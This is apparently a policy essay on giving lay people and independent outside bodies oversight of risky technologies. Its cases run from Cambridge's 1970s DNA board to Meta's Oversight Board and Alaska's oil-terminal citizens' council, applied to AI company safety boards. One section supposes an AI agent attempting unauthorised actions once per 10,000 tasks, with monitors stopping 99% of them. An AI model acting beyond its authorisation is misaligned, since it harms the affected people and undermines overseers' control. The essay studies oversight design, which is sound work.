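The most important safeguard was that all P3 experiments would have to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought this strict enough for P4 work and did not believe that any of the other 12 sites funded by the NIH required it. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor, who by then chaired the board, told Dalton that the members expected the national rules to downgrade some P4 experiments to P3 and wanted a precaution in place in case that happened. Meselson nevertheless praised the board, as did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

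The council adopted the board's eight proposals in early 1977. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci tried and failed to ban the research outright, then voted with the other councillors but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The new law prohibited P4 work and created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the universities' own committees.

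### What the residents changed

The board made the rules stricter. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city had forbidden experiments that were "legal by NIH". Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, accepted that many biologists felt handicapped. But he thought that if no organism was safe enough for an experiment, the rule gave them a reason to create one.

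Cambridge's rules also covered workers whom the national guidelines had overlooked. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and a lack of clean places to eat. Cambridge later required technician representatives on each university's biohazards committee and safety training for workers. According to the National Library of Medicine, neither requirement was in the NIH guidelines. A technician who handles the bacteria every day faces more of the risk than the professor who designed the experiment, and may know more about how people in the laboratory really behave.

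In 1980 the board raised a question that specialists had skipped. The biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge, and the city recalled the board to examine the plan. The board found that many buildings around the site used wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, which often leaked into basements. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would drain into them. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. Asking about the sewers took no training in molecular biology, and they were a real route by which organisms could escape. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but its president still had to take samples from the sewers.

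This oversight almost disappeared between the two inquiries. By 1979 the biohazards committee had too few members left to lawfully enforce anything, and an ordinance passed in 1978 had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Biogen's own enquiry about the site revealed the mistake. Residents had been alert while the subject was frightening and in the news, but a committee has to keep working after public attention fades.

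Biogen helped write the replacement. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it objected to a yearly review of its permit, because the city could then have withdrawn permission after the company had spent millions of dollars on the site. The council replaced the yearly review with a yearly inspection and passed the ordinance 8–1 in April 1981. It also made companies share the cost of the enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993), the NIH guidelines stay in force in Cambridge even if the NIH abolishes them.

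### How outside seats became routine

American research institutions must give outsiders seats on three kinds of committee under the NIH guidelines for genetic research, the federal Common Rule for human research, and the Animal Welfare Act regulations.

| Committee | Smallest permitted size | Outside or lay seats |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee, for recombinant DNA and similar work | 5 | At least two unaffiliated members, who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment |
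| Institutional review board, for research on people | 5 | At least one unaffiliated member and at least one whose main concerns are not scientific |
| Institutional animal care and use committee | 3 | At least one unaffiliated member, who represents the community's interest in the proper treatment of animals |

These minimums are weaker than they look. The guidelines require only two unaffiliated members on a biosafety committee of any size, so the required share falls from 40% on a committee of five to 13% on a committee of 15. On a review board, one person can fill both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated seats. The Common Rule requires a nonscientist to be present when a board approves research at a meeting, but it doesn't require the unaffiliated member to be there. A board could therefore approve a study with a university lawyer as its nonscientist and no outsider present.

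The institutions also choose the unaffiliated members of their own committees. Cambridge's residents, by contrast, reported to a city that could stop the research. A lay member of an AI company's safety review board would be in much the same position as the unaffiliated members.

Since June 2025, the NIH has required institutions to post the approved minutes of their biosafety committees on a public website. The minutes can show whether an unaffiliated member attended and what the committee decided. They are less likely to show whether that member's question changed the decision, because secretaries often record a discussion without naming the speakers.

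The NIH's authority comes from its grants, so its guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal research money. That is why Cambridge had to write its own rules for Biogen. A similar rule tied to federal grants would not bind AI companies that pay for their own research.

### Evidence on influence and on trust

Research on biobanks gives some idea of what changes when an institution involves members of the public. A biobank stores blood or tissue, along with personal data, for later research. Running one raises questions about consent, privacy and access that science alone cannot answer. *The reported impact of public involvement in biobanks* (Luna Puerta, Kendall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 41 studies of 31 biobanks, mostly in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Most of the reported effects were narrow, such as improving consent forms or helping to recruit more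 donors. Some studies claimed broader effects but defined and measured them vaguely.

The reviewers relied on reports from each study's authors, who sometimes had an interest in showing that involvement had worked. Even so, they mostly claimed that involvement had made the biobank run more smoothly. Helping an institution recruit donors is useful, but it is very different from telling the institution that it should not proceed. In a few cases patients had much more power. A French association of people with neuromuscular disease and their parents, with 4,500 members, ran its own biobank and decided which researchers could use the samples.

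These results suggest that the task an institution gives outsiders limits what they can change, but they don't show that lay people lack the ability to do more. Dry, Garrett and colleagues tested that ability in California in *Community recommendations on biobank governance* (2017). They recruited residents of different ages, ethnic groups and levels of education from respondents to an earlier health survey. Fifty-one completed four full days of discussion in Los Angeles or San Francisco, after reading a briefing book and questioning experts. Moderators without a background in the subject ran the small groups, so participants could not simply defer to them. The researchers drafted recommendations from what participants had said, and the participants then revised the wording and voted anonymously.

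The two groups produced 57 recommendations. Twenty-three were similar at both sites and won at least 80% support at each, including a role for community members in running biobanks. Two separate groups of ordinary people studied a technical subject and largely agreed on many points. However, the research team chose the general topics and drafted the text, which may have made the groups' recommendations more alike. The study ended with the vote, so it doesn't show whether the University of California took the advice.

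Evidence that lay members increase public trust is weaker. According to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), slides for a forum, public participation on biosafety committees brings "good will and credibility over time". The slides contrast Cambridge, where recent disputes over laboratories have been about noise, light and parking, with nearby towns where people still argue from fear. But the department helps run the system it praises, and Cambridge differs from those towns in other ways. It has had half a century to get used to laboratories, and many of its residents work in them.

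The order of events in Cambridge also makes it hard to credit the original board with easing public fear, which persisted after its 1977 report. When Biogen arrived in 1980, a former member of the board spoke at the hearing as "Mrs. Average Citizen" and said that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". Serving on the board had not made her an advocate for the industry. Two years later, when Biogen applied to expand, no residents came to object. The city had passed its stricter ordinance by then, but Biogen was also promising jobs on land that had stood empty since a failed government project. Even Vellucci came round, telling the head of another biotechnology company in private that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted him in the city, mainly for the taxes and jobs.

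Companies' confidence is easier to document. In 1980, a Biogen executive argued for locating in Cambridge because "the battle" there had already been fought, while the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. When the Genetics Institute planned a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, two hundred people turned out to question the company about it. The company gave up on the site and eventually settled in Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008) conclude in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's strict ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that kept the industry in the city. About 130 companies now hold permits there. This is good evidence that public oversight need not drive an industry away, but investors can value a settled rule whether or not residents trust it.

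### Patients at the FDA, and a proposal for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale, has given lay people a regular role for about three decades. During the AIDS epidemic, patients campaigned for their experience to count in drug development. The agency's Patient Representative Program now recruits and trains people with personal experience of a disease. They advise on how to design clinical trials, which results to measure, what a drug's label should say and whether the drug's benefits justify its risks.

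Someone who has lived with a disease knows things that a pharmacologist may not. Suppose a cancer drug extends life by two months on average but leaves most patients too tired to get out of bed. A statistician can establish both facts, but patients have more standing than anyone else on the committee to judge whether the extra two months are worth it, even if they disagree among themselves.

Representatives who join an FDA advisory committee become special government employees, so federal conflict-of-interest rules apply to them. They can vote, although the agency does not have to follow the committee's advice. Some common worries about lay members are that they can't follow the discussion or that a drug company could get a sympathetic patient appointed. Training helps with the first, and the conflict rules make the second harder. The representatives also advise a regulator that has the power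 to refuse to approve the drug.

Anna Lenhart, a technology policy researcher, proposes in *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the US government copy the programme for AI. "Decision subjects" are the people affected when software helps to decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail, and they seldom have any say in how that software works. Lenhart wants the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to try including them when it purchases such systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would do the same when it helps to write technical standards, and Congress could add a similar programme to new AI laws.

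Part of her argument is mathematical. Developers often check for discrimination with fairness metrics, which compare a system's results for different groups. Several of these metrics are reasonable, but a system often can't satisfy them all at once.

Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime if released. There are 100 people in each of two groups. In group A, 50 would reoffend, and in group B, 20 would. The software flags 60% of the future offenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group would in fact reoffend:

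| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The software seems fair in that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, but unfair in that a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment can equalise all of these figures unless the software makes no mistakes. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more, and Lenhart argues that the people who will live with the result should take part.

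She also warns about participation-washing, and about programmes that exploit participants or are hard for them to attend. Pay is one safeguard. A company that doesn't pay its lay members will mostly attract people who can afford to work for nothing. Dry and her colleagues gave each participant $100 a day plus transport, and provided interpreters for Spanish speakers.

Lenhart's plan fits some AI decisions much better than others. Someone rejected by a hiring system belongs to a recognisable group with a particular complaint. But a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) can do thousands of different jobs, and a serious accident could harm people who have never used it. Her plan also relies on a government that can decline to buy a system, whereas a lay member inside an AI company would have to persuade the people who want to sell it.

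### What a lay member could judge at an AI company

Suppose an embedded evaluator reports to a company's safety review board on a new model that will work as an agent. The evaluator estimates that the model attempts an unauthorised action once in every 10,000 tasks, and that the company's monitors stop 99% of these actions. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will attempt about 1,000 such actions daily, and about ten will get through.

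A lay member could not tell whether the estimate of 99 in 100 is sound, because checking it takes the evaluator's specialist skills. One who pretended otherwise would do harm, because their confident endorsement of a bad test might reassure people who ought to worry.

Once the board has the estimate of ten failures a day, a lay member can judge many of the remaining questions as well as an engineer can. These include what a failure would look like to the person it affects, whether that person would ever find out, and whether the company could release the model to fewer customers first. A lay member can also check whether the company has decided in advance who will tell the people affected, how soon, and who will pay for the damage. The board must also decide whether ten failures a day is acceptable at all, and the engineers work for a company that stands to gain if the board says yes.

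Lay members are particularly well suited to reviewing what a company discloses about an incident. Staff who have spent weeks on the incident easily lose sight of what an outsider would want to know, and they have reasons to keep the announcement brief. A lay member can read the draft and point out any sentences that would mislead the public.

The evaluator would have to report directly to the whole board, because if managers summarise the findings first, the lay member can judge only the summary. The Cambridge board avoided this problem by questioning scientists from both sides itself. Cambridge also allowed its board to hire consultants, and an AI company could similarly let lay members call a second specialist whenever they doubted the first.

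Giving members enough time would be harder. The Cambridge residents held around 35 meetings on one technique at two universities, while the research they were reviewing was paused. AI companies release new models every few months and will rarely agree to wait that long, so they would need members who already understood the subject when a decision had to be made.

Standing members can learn the subject, but they may also become insiders. After two years of friendly meetings, it gets harder to ask a question that will prolong the meeting. The biologist Phillip Sharp, who showed the Cambridge board around MIT and later co-founded Biogen, recalls in *From Controversy to Cure* that "we built a relationship". The relationship may have helped the residents understand the research, and may also have made them less likely to oppose it.

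Fixed terms and a larger pool of members would limit the problem. The Peninsula Research Bank in Britain has 27 lay members, and between two and six of them attend each steering committee meeting, so no single person has to represent the public every time. Training from outside the company would also help. Cambridge Public Health Department ran sessions on the role of community members, including a mock committee meeting, according to the programme for its *2023 Cambridge Biosafety Forum* (2023).

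### Expertise, secrecy and tokenism

Critics of lay membership say that people who do not understand a technology will make bad rules for it. Meselson made this kind of complaint in 1977, and later experience partly supports him. Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research anywhere, including places that never required the weakened bacteria for P3 work, so the extra rule may have added little safety. Local limits can also move research elsewhere without stopping it. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, another founder of Biogen, did important experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that Cambridge's regulations would delay him.

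But the residents took the precaution from a University of Michigan study in which specialists and administrators had considered the same problem. Nobel laureates were arguing on both sides in 1976, so the residents could not have known how the next 50 years would turn out. The board was cautious, but it rejected the ban that the mayor wanted. The episode suggests that lay members with enough time and access to rival experts can reach a defensible decision, though perhaps a more cautious one than necessary. It is weaker evidence that a lay member could do so after reading a 200-page risk report the night before a vote.

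Companies would worry more about secrecy, as they do with embedded evaluators, but most lay members would need much less confidential material. To decide whether ten failures a day is acceptable, they need the evaluator's conclusions and doubts and an honest description of the harm, but not the model's code or step-by-step instructions for an attack.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with the promise that lay members will tell the public what they saw. A member who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement can only say that the meeting took place. Carbone (2021), in *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, describes a milder version of this problem from his years as a laboratory vet and ethics committee administrator. He writes of showing visitors around, "My audience may control the questions, but I still control the answers." When he later asked 20 private universities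 how many mice and rats they used, only five told him.

An AI company could promise to publish how each member voted and to let any member who disagreed with a decision explain why in public, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. The company might keep a promise this narrow, which would give a dissenting lay member a right much like METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions.

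The most damaging objection is tokenism. A single lay member among ten specialists can't win a vote and may feel too intimidated to speak, yet the company can still name that member in its press release. Adding lay seats would help. So would letting lay members put items on the agenda, because someone who can only answer the company's questions will seldom change what it does.

How members are chosen also matters. Carbone argues that laboratories should invite animal welfare advocates onto their ethics committees, because advocates care enough to look for hidden problems and an uninvolved member of the public may not. In Cambridge, Sullivan kept declared partisans off the board as far as he could, because he thought they would spend their time fighting each other and leave the other members out. Both have a point. A company that appoints only people without strong opinions may get members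 who never object, while appointing its fiercest critics may lead to shouting matches but would make people less likely to suspect the company of choosing friends.

If the company chooses the members, it can also decline to reappoint anyone who proves difficult, and a larger committee or better training would not change that. The residents of Cambridge were free to be difficult because Harvard and MIT had not appointed them and could not dismiss them, and because the city council had already stopped the experiments.

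## The case for a standing outside body with its own charter and budget

Supporters of a standing outside body argue that a company can easily limit the influence of one or two outsiders on its own committee, because it picks them, sets their agenda and decides whether to keep them. They therefore want outsiders to have their own institution, with members the company did not choose, funding it can't withdraw, written rules about what it must disclose, and the right to speak in public. A lone committee member who keeps losing votes can do little except resign, while an institution can hire an expert, publish a study and press the same complaint for ten years.

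### What two members of Meta's Oversight Board propose

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In July 2026 two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos, argued in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies need something similar. They accept that legislation is necessary but think it moves too slowly to keep up with each generation of technology. They want companies to create institutions that can respond faster, and they set three requirements.

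The outside body must be independent and representative. Independence means that it makes some decisions that bind the company, controls its own membership, and has money that the company can't take back after an unwelcome ruling. Its members should also come from different regions and cultures.

The body must apply standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient. These could be rules the company has committed to in advance, such as a charter, or international human rights law, which no company wrote and which the Oversight Board uses.

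The body must also publish its decisions, the reasons for them and the company's responses. Published decisions create precedents, so outsiders can compare each new decision with earlier ones and ask why they differ.

Yoshino and Lemos add that members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. By these standards they find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust too secretive and its trustees' one-year terms too short.

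They are writing about their own institution, which they call a work in progress. The Board may also gain if AI companies take the advice. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza promises to share its lessons with AI developers, and Quartz (2026) mentions talks about a possible expansion to other organisations. The argument may still be right, and the Board's record is public enough to test it.

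The requirement for outside standards is the hardest to carry over to AI. Human rights law provides a lot of guidance on when a company may silence someone, but much less on whether ten unauthorised actions a day by an AI agent are acceptable. An overseer of AI safety would probably have to apply the company's own safety framework, which the company could weaken a week before a launch. A charter could prevent this by requiring months of public notice, or the overseer's consent, before the company relaxes a rule.

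### How the Oversight Board works

Meta, then called Facebook, paid $130 million into a trust in 2019 to set up the Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back. The money goes to a separate company, Oversight Board LLC, which runs the Board's operations. Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other founding members. The Board now helps choose new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. More recently, the co-chairs joined the LLC's managers, so the same group is now responsible for strategy, budget and operations.

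A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to restore a post that Meta removed or remove one that Meta left up. Meta can also refer difficult cases itself. A panel of members reviews the case, questions Meta and explains its decision in writing. Meta must follow the ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also make recommendations about the underlying policy, which Meta must respond to publicly but may reject.

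The Oversight Board can make binding decisions about individual posts, but it can only advise Meta on policy. If Meta removes a post that quotes a terrorist group in order to condemn it, the Board can order Meta to restore the post. It can also recommend that Meta rewrite its rule to protect people who criticise such groups, which would help far more users, but Meta could decline and go on removing similar posts.

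### What Meta does with the advice

Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions in which Meta had to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on posts. The effect of the Board's recommendations is less clear. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and classes 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. A recommendation in progress can still stall, and one that describes existing work may have changed nothing.

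These qualifications tend to disappear when people repeat the figure. Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the company has implemented about 75%. An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by status. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, had classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two. The "in progress" category can therefore be large, though these counts cover only the recommendations in that appendix and don't show how many Meta has completed since 2021.

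Some of the changes have helped users. Following the Board's guidance, Meta now gives users a more specific notice when it removes a post that a government reported as illegal. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that over one year the rate at which the company notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Users who know that a government asked for the removal can at least complain about that request. But a simple percentage of accepted recommendations gives a better-worded notice the same weight as a new policy on political speech.

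The Board also has little control over which big questions reach it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech, without first asking the Board for an advisory opinion. The Board later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure. Meta did ask for advice on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts, to other countries, but only after it had chosen the system to replace fact-checkers in the United States. The Board's remit has nevertheless grown. Turner reports that the Board has agreed to review, for the first time, how Meta disables whole accounts.

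In May 2026 Carozza announced that Meta had secured the Board's operations through 2028. Meta did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost cites a Reuters figure of $13 million. Under its previous commitment, made in 2024, Meta was to pay at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz. If the $13 million has to cover all of 2028, the Board will have less than half its former annual minimum. Quartz also cites an Engadget report that the Board had received only half of the 2028 money while talks about its future continued. An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid, but it does not guarantee the next payment.

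### Three company bodies that did not last

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, set up a panel of Independent Reviewers in 2016 to scrutinise its work with British hospitals. DeepMind was developing an app that warned doctors when a patient's kidneys might be failing, and critics objected to how many patient records it had received. The reviewers, who were unpaid public figures, published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Alphabet. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel closed. The reviewers could publish criticism, but their mandate covered only one unit of DeepMind, and it ended when Alphabet reorganised that unit.

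In March 2019 Google named eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier recount in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The council never met. Because Google had picked every member, it could not point to an outside procedure when people asked why James was there, and an independent budget would not have helped.

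Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with some influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers that could be used in schools. It had not consulted the board about this plan first, according to Schuett and colleagues, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project. The resignations may have contributed to the pause, but members can resign only once, and the board effectively ended when they left. Later that year Axon replaced it with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

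Two of these bodies could publish their views, but that did not protect them. The company's management had created all three and could reorganise, close or bypass them.

### A citizens' council at an oil terminal

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The ship had loaded at Valdez, at a terminal that Alyeska Pipeline Service Company runs for its owners, a group of oil companies. Before the spill, Alyeska had rejected a proposal for a citizens' group to advise it on the environment, according to a letter by Steiner (1994). After the spill the owners changed Alyeska's management, and the new managers agreed to fund such a group, which became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC).

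The two sides signed a contract in February 1990, and Congress put citizen oversight into federal law that August. The findings in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* describe a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the disaster. Congress hoped that residents would counter that complacency. It modeled the arrangement on the one at the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Scotland's Shetland Islands, where industry, government and local people already worked together.

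The seats belong to communities and groups that a spill could harm. PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025), an application to the US Coast Guard, lists 19 member organisations. They include a fishermen's association, fish farmers, Alaska Native corporations and villages, a coalition of seven environmental groups, the tourism industry, and the towns and boroughs affected by the spill. Each organisation names its own representative and can replace that person. Government agencies have seats without votes, and Alyeska has no seat.

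This gives residents a clear way to hold the council accountable. A fisherman who thinks the council is too soft on the oil industry can complain to the fishermen's association, which can send someone tougher. Facebook users can't do anything similar with the Oversight Board. Terms last two years, but organisations may reappoint the same person indefinitely. In March 2026 PWSRCAC (2026) wrote to the mayor of Whittier that the term of the city's representative, who had served since 2015, was about to expire. Long service helps representatives master a technical subject, but it can also make them too comfortable with the industry.

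Alyeska pays almost all of the council's costs. Under PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the company guarantees annual funding and access to its facilities, and gives up "any degree of control over the formation or operation of the corporation". The contract runs for as long as oil flows through the Alaskan pipeline, and the parties renegotiate the funding every three years. The council received $2 million a year at first and about $4.27 million in its 2025 financial year. American consumer prices have more than doubled since 1990, so inflation accounts for most or all of the increase.

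Federal law gives Alyeska a strong reason to keep funding the existing council. Congress designed a default council with 13 voting members, six appointed by the state's governor from lists supplied by interest groups and one selected by each of seven towns and boroughs. Under the default rules, the terminal and tanker operators must fund that council to keep their spill-response plans approved. The existing council takes its place as long as Alyeska funds it by contract and the federal government certifies every year that it is broadly representative and serves the law's purposes. If Alyeska stopped paying, the default rules would apply and the approval of its spill plans would be at risk. Meta would face no such penalty if it let the Oversight Board's money run out.

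The annual certificate is also a weakness, because the council depends on the government to renew its standing even though part of its work is to criticise government agencies. The council's role is purely advisory, so it can't order Alyeska to repair anything.

### What the council's own studies have changed

With its own money, the council can commission studies of problems that Alyeska would rather put off. An asphalt liner around the terminal's 14 crude oil storage tanks is supposed to hold the oil if a tank leaks. The liner is close to 50 years old and buried under several feet of gravel, and investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in it. In 2019 the council asked the state regulator to make sure the liner would still work. It then hired engineers, who reported in 2023 that electrical surveys could find damage through the gravel, and that Alyeska would have to test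 at least a fifth of the liner to be confident in the result.

Alyeska tried the method on a small scale in July 2024. The state regulator requires it to start inspecting by July 2026 and finish by November 2028. In August 2025 the company announced that it would flood the area with water instead, and the council began preparing comments on the new plan. If Alyeska meets the final deadline, nine years will have passed since the council's request, which is very slow for a safeguard against oil reaching groundwater. But an unpaid adviser on a company committee would probably have given up long before then, and the council could pay its own engineers to respond to each new proposal.

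Workers have also used the council to report safety concerns. In 2022 snow and ice badly damaged vents on several of the oil tanks. Current and former employees went to the council with concerns about the vents and other matters, and it commissioned an investigation by the lawyer Billie Garde. Her 2023 report documented unacceptable risks at the terminal. Alyeska responded with internal reviews, an outside audit, more training and a review of delayed maintenance. Alaska's two senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine how well public agencies were supervising the terminal. The council still hears from worried employees. This account comes from the council's own application for recertification, where it has a strong reason to appear useful, but Alyeska's reviews and the senators' request were specific responses to the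 report.

The council's access has limits despite the contract. In August 2023 a fire broke out near one of the tanks, and Alyeska investigated. The council asked the company and the state fire marshal for the report, but more than two years later it still had not received a copy. A right to enter a site doesn't guarantee a right to every document about it, so outsiders negotiating a charter should ask for both.

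The council has also helped to settle technical arguments by sharing an expert with its opponents. In 1995 oil shippers, residents and officials disagreed about whether existing and proposed safety measures worked, and until then each side had brought its own experts to such disputes. The shippers, the council, the state and the Coast Guard formed a joint committee, which hired one team of consultants. Merrick, van Dorp and colleagues (2002), in *The Prince William Sound Risk Assessment*, describe the model they built. It estimates how often each combination of traffic, wind, ice and other conditions occurs, how likely a mechanical failure or human error is in those conditions, and how likely that failure or error is to end in an accident. The consultants multiplied the three probabilities and added up the results over all the combinations:

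*P*(accident) = Σ *P*(conditions) × *P*(failure | conditions) × *P*(accident | failure, conditions)

Suppose that high winds and ice occur together 2% of the time, that a tanker's steering fails in one of every 1,000 such periods, and that one failure in ten ends in a collision. This combination would add 0.02 × 0.001 × 0.1, or two in a million, to the total.

The shipping companies supplied confidential records of mechanical failures. Where records were missing, the consultants asked captains, pilots and engineers to compare pairs of situations and judge which was more dangerous. They then simulated 25 years of traffic in five-minute steps.

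The consultants found that tanker groundings in the narrow passages, which most people in the area had feared, made up only about 15% of the expected accidents. Collisions in and near the port, mainly with fishing boats, made up 60%, but few of these boats were large enough to pierce a tanker's hull. The tugs meant to protect tankers were also a large source of expected oil spills, because returning tugs could hit outbound tankers. These findings were unflattering to everyone on the committee, since the council represents the owners of the fishing boats and the industry had introduced the tugs to make tankers safer.

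Merrick and colleagues estimate that measures taken since the *Exxon Valdez* spill had already cut the frequency of accidents by 75%, and that further measures could cut the remainder by 68%. Together these would leave about eight accidents for every 100 before the spill (25% × 32%). The estimates come from a model and were reported by the people who built it, and the council was only one of four parties in charge. But the parties believed the results enough to spend millions of dollars acting on them, including on a more powerful tug.

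### Influence and trust in Alaska

Independent evaluators are more guarded about the council than its own publications are. GAO's *Oil Spill Prevention* (1993) credits the Prince William Sound council and a sister council in Cook Inlet, also in Alaska, with many positive changes and a significant increase in citizens' involvement. But GAO also found continuing dissension and mistrust, and concluded that the effective partnership Congress had wanted did not yet exist.

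Seven years later, *Resources, political support, and citizen participation in environment policy* (Busenberg, 2000) used the council to test a common belief that citizens' groups become more effective when they have more money and technical help. The council had more of both than any other citizens' group in the published research, yet it had only uneven success in getting its proposals adopted. A large budget lets outsiders find a problem and explain it well, but they still need someone else to agree to fix it.

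Congress had predicted that "only when local citizens are involved in the process will the trust develop". GAO's finding concerns relations among the organisations that had to work together, not residents' opinion of the oil industry. Residents might trust the council because it quarrels with Alyeska, and a survey about Alyeska alone would not show this. Congress also expected similar programmes at other major American oil terminals, but more than 30 years later the law still provides for only the two in Alaska.

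### France's local information commissions

France has given residents near nuclear sites a comparable role without making them depend on the operator's money. The government began encouraging local information commissions in 1981, and a law on nuclear transparency made them compulsory in 2006. The head of the elected council in each *département*, roughly a county, appoints the members. Local politicians hold at least half the seats, and environmental groups, trade unions, business representatives and experts share the rest.

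The operator must answer a commission's requests for information, and the commission can pay for its own measurements and expert studies. The commission at Fessenheim, near the German border, hired independent scientists to examine a reactor's ten-yearly safety inspection as early as 1989. Like the Alaskan council, the commissions advise and publish but can't shut anything down.

The stakes of an outside body's members matter as well as the source of its money. A publicly funded French commission doesn't need to please the operator to get its budget renewed, but many of its members are politicians from towns that rely on the plant for jobs and tax revenue. They may be as reluctant as the operator to hear that the plant should close. Alaska's fishermen, by contrast, earn their living from the water that a spill would pollute.

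### The six bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints members | Who pays | What members may see | May they publish? | Does anything bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Trustees, with the Board; Meta helped to choose the first members | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Yes | Rulings on individual posts; not policy advice |
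| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers (2016–18) | DeepMind | DeepMind; members unpaid | The company's health work | Yes, in annual reports | No |
| Google's advisory council (2019) | Google | Google | Closed before it met | Closed before it met | No |
| Axon's AI ethics board (to 2022) | Axon | Axon | Products that Axon brought to it | Yes | No |
| Prince William Sound council (since 1990) | Affected communities and interest groups | Alyeska, under a lasting contract | The terminal, but not every document | Yes | No |
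| French nuclear commissions (since 1981) | Head of the elected local council | State and local government | Information the operator must provide on request | Yes | No |

Unlike the others, the bodies that have lasted have members chosen by someone other than the company's management, at least after the first appointments, and funding that the company can't cut off all at once. Binding power doesn't distinguish the two groups, since the Alaskan council and the French commissions have none. Neither does the right to publish, which the reviewers at DeepMind and Axon also had.

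Six cases can't prove that these features kept the bodies alive. A company that tolerates criticism may be more likely to grant a strong charter, in which case its tolerance would explain both the charter and the body's survival. The Alaskan and French bodies also have legal backing and monitor fixed sites, whose neighbours stay interested because they can't easily move. Survival is a low standard too, because a body might last for decades by never causing trouble. Outsiders can learn more from its record of inconvenient findings than from its age.

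### Designing such a body for an AI company

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that an ethics board could do at an AI company. It could:

- advise the directors on strategy;
- oversee the release of models and the publication of research;
- help to assess particular risks;
- review how the company manages risk in general;
- interpret the company's ethical principles;
- give whistleblowers a safe place to report.

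They think an extra layer of review is generally desirable when the danger is catastrophic, but that it could backfire. If the company's own teams expect the board to catch their mistakes, they may check less carefully, which is dangerous if the board can do only a quick check. A part-time board might not have time to review risk management properly, and most of its members would probably lack the skill. They consider the whistleblowing role very promising but easy to get wrong. Employees have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one member needs relevant experience. Workers at Valdez took their worries to the citizens' council, which suggests that an outside body can earn that trust, at least when management can't dismiss its members.

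A standing body could also give embedded evaluators an independence they can't secure for themselves. At present an AI company chooses its own evaluators and can decline to invite them back. If an outside body with its own budget hired them, they could report a serious fault without worrying about losing the company's next contract. The body would get the technical skill its own members lacked, as the Alaskan council does when it hires engineers.

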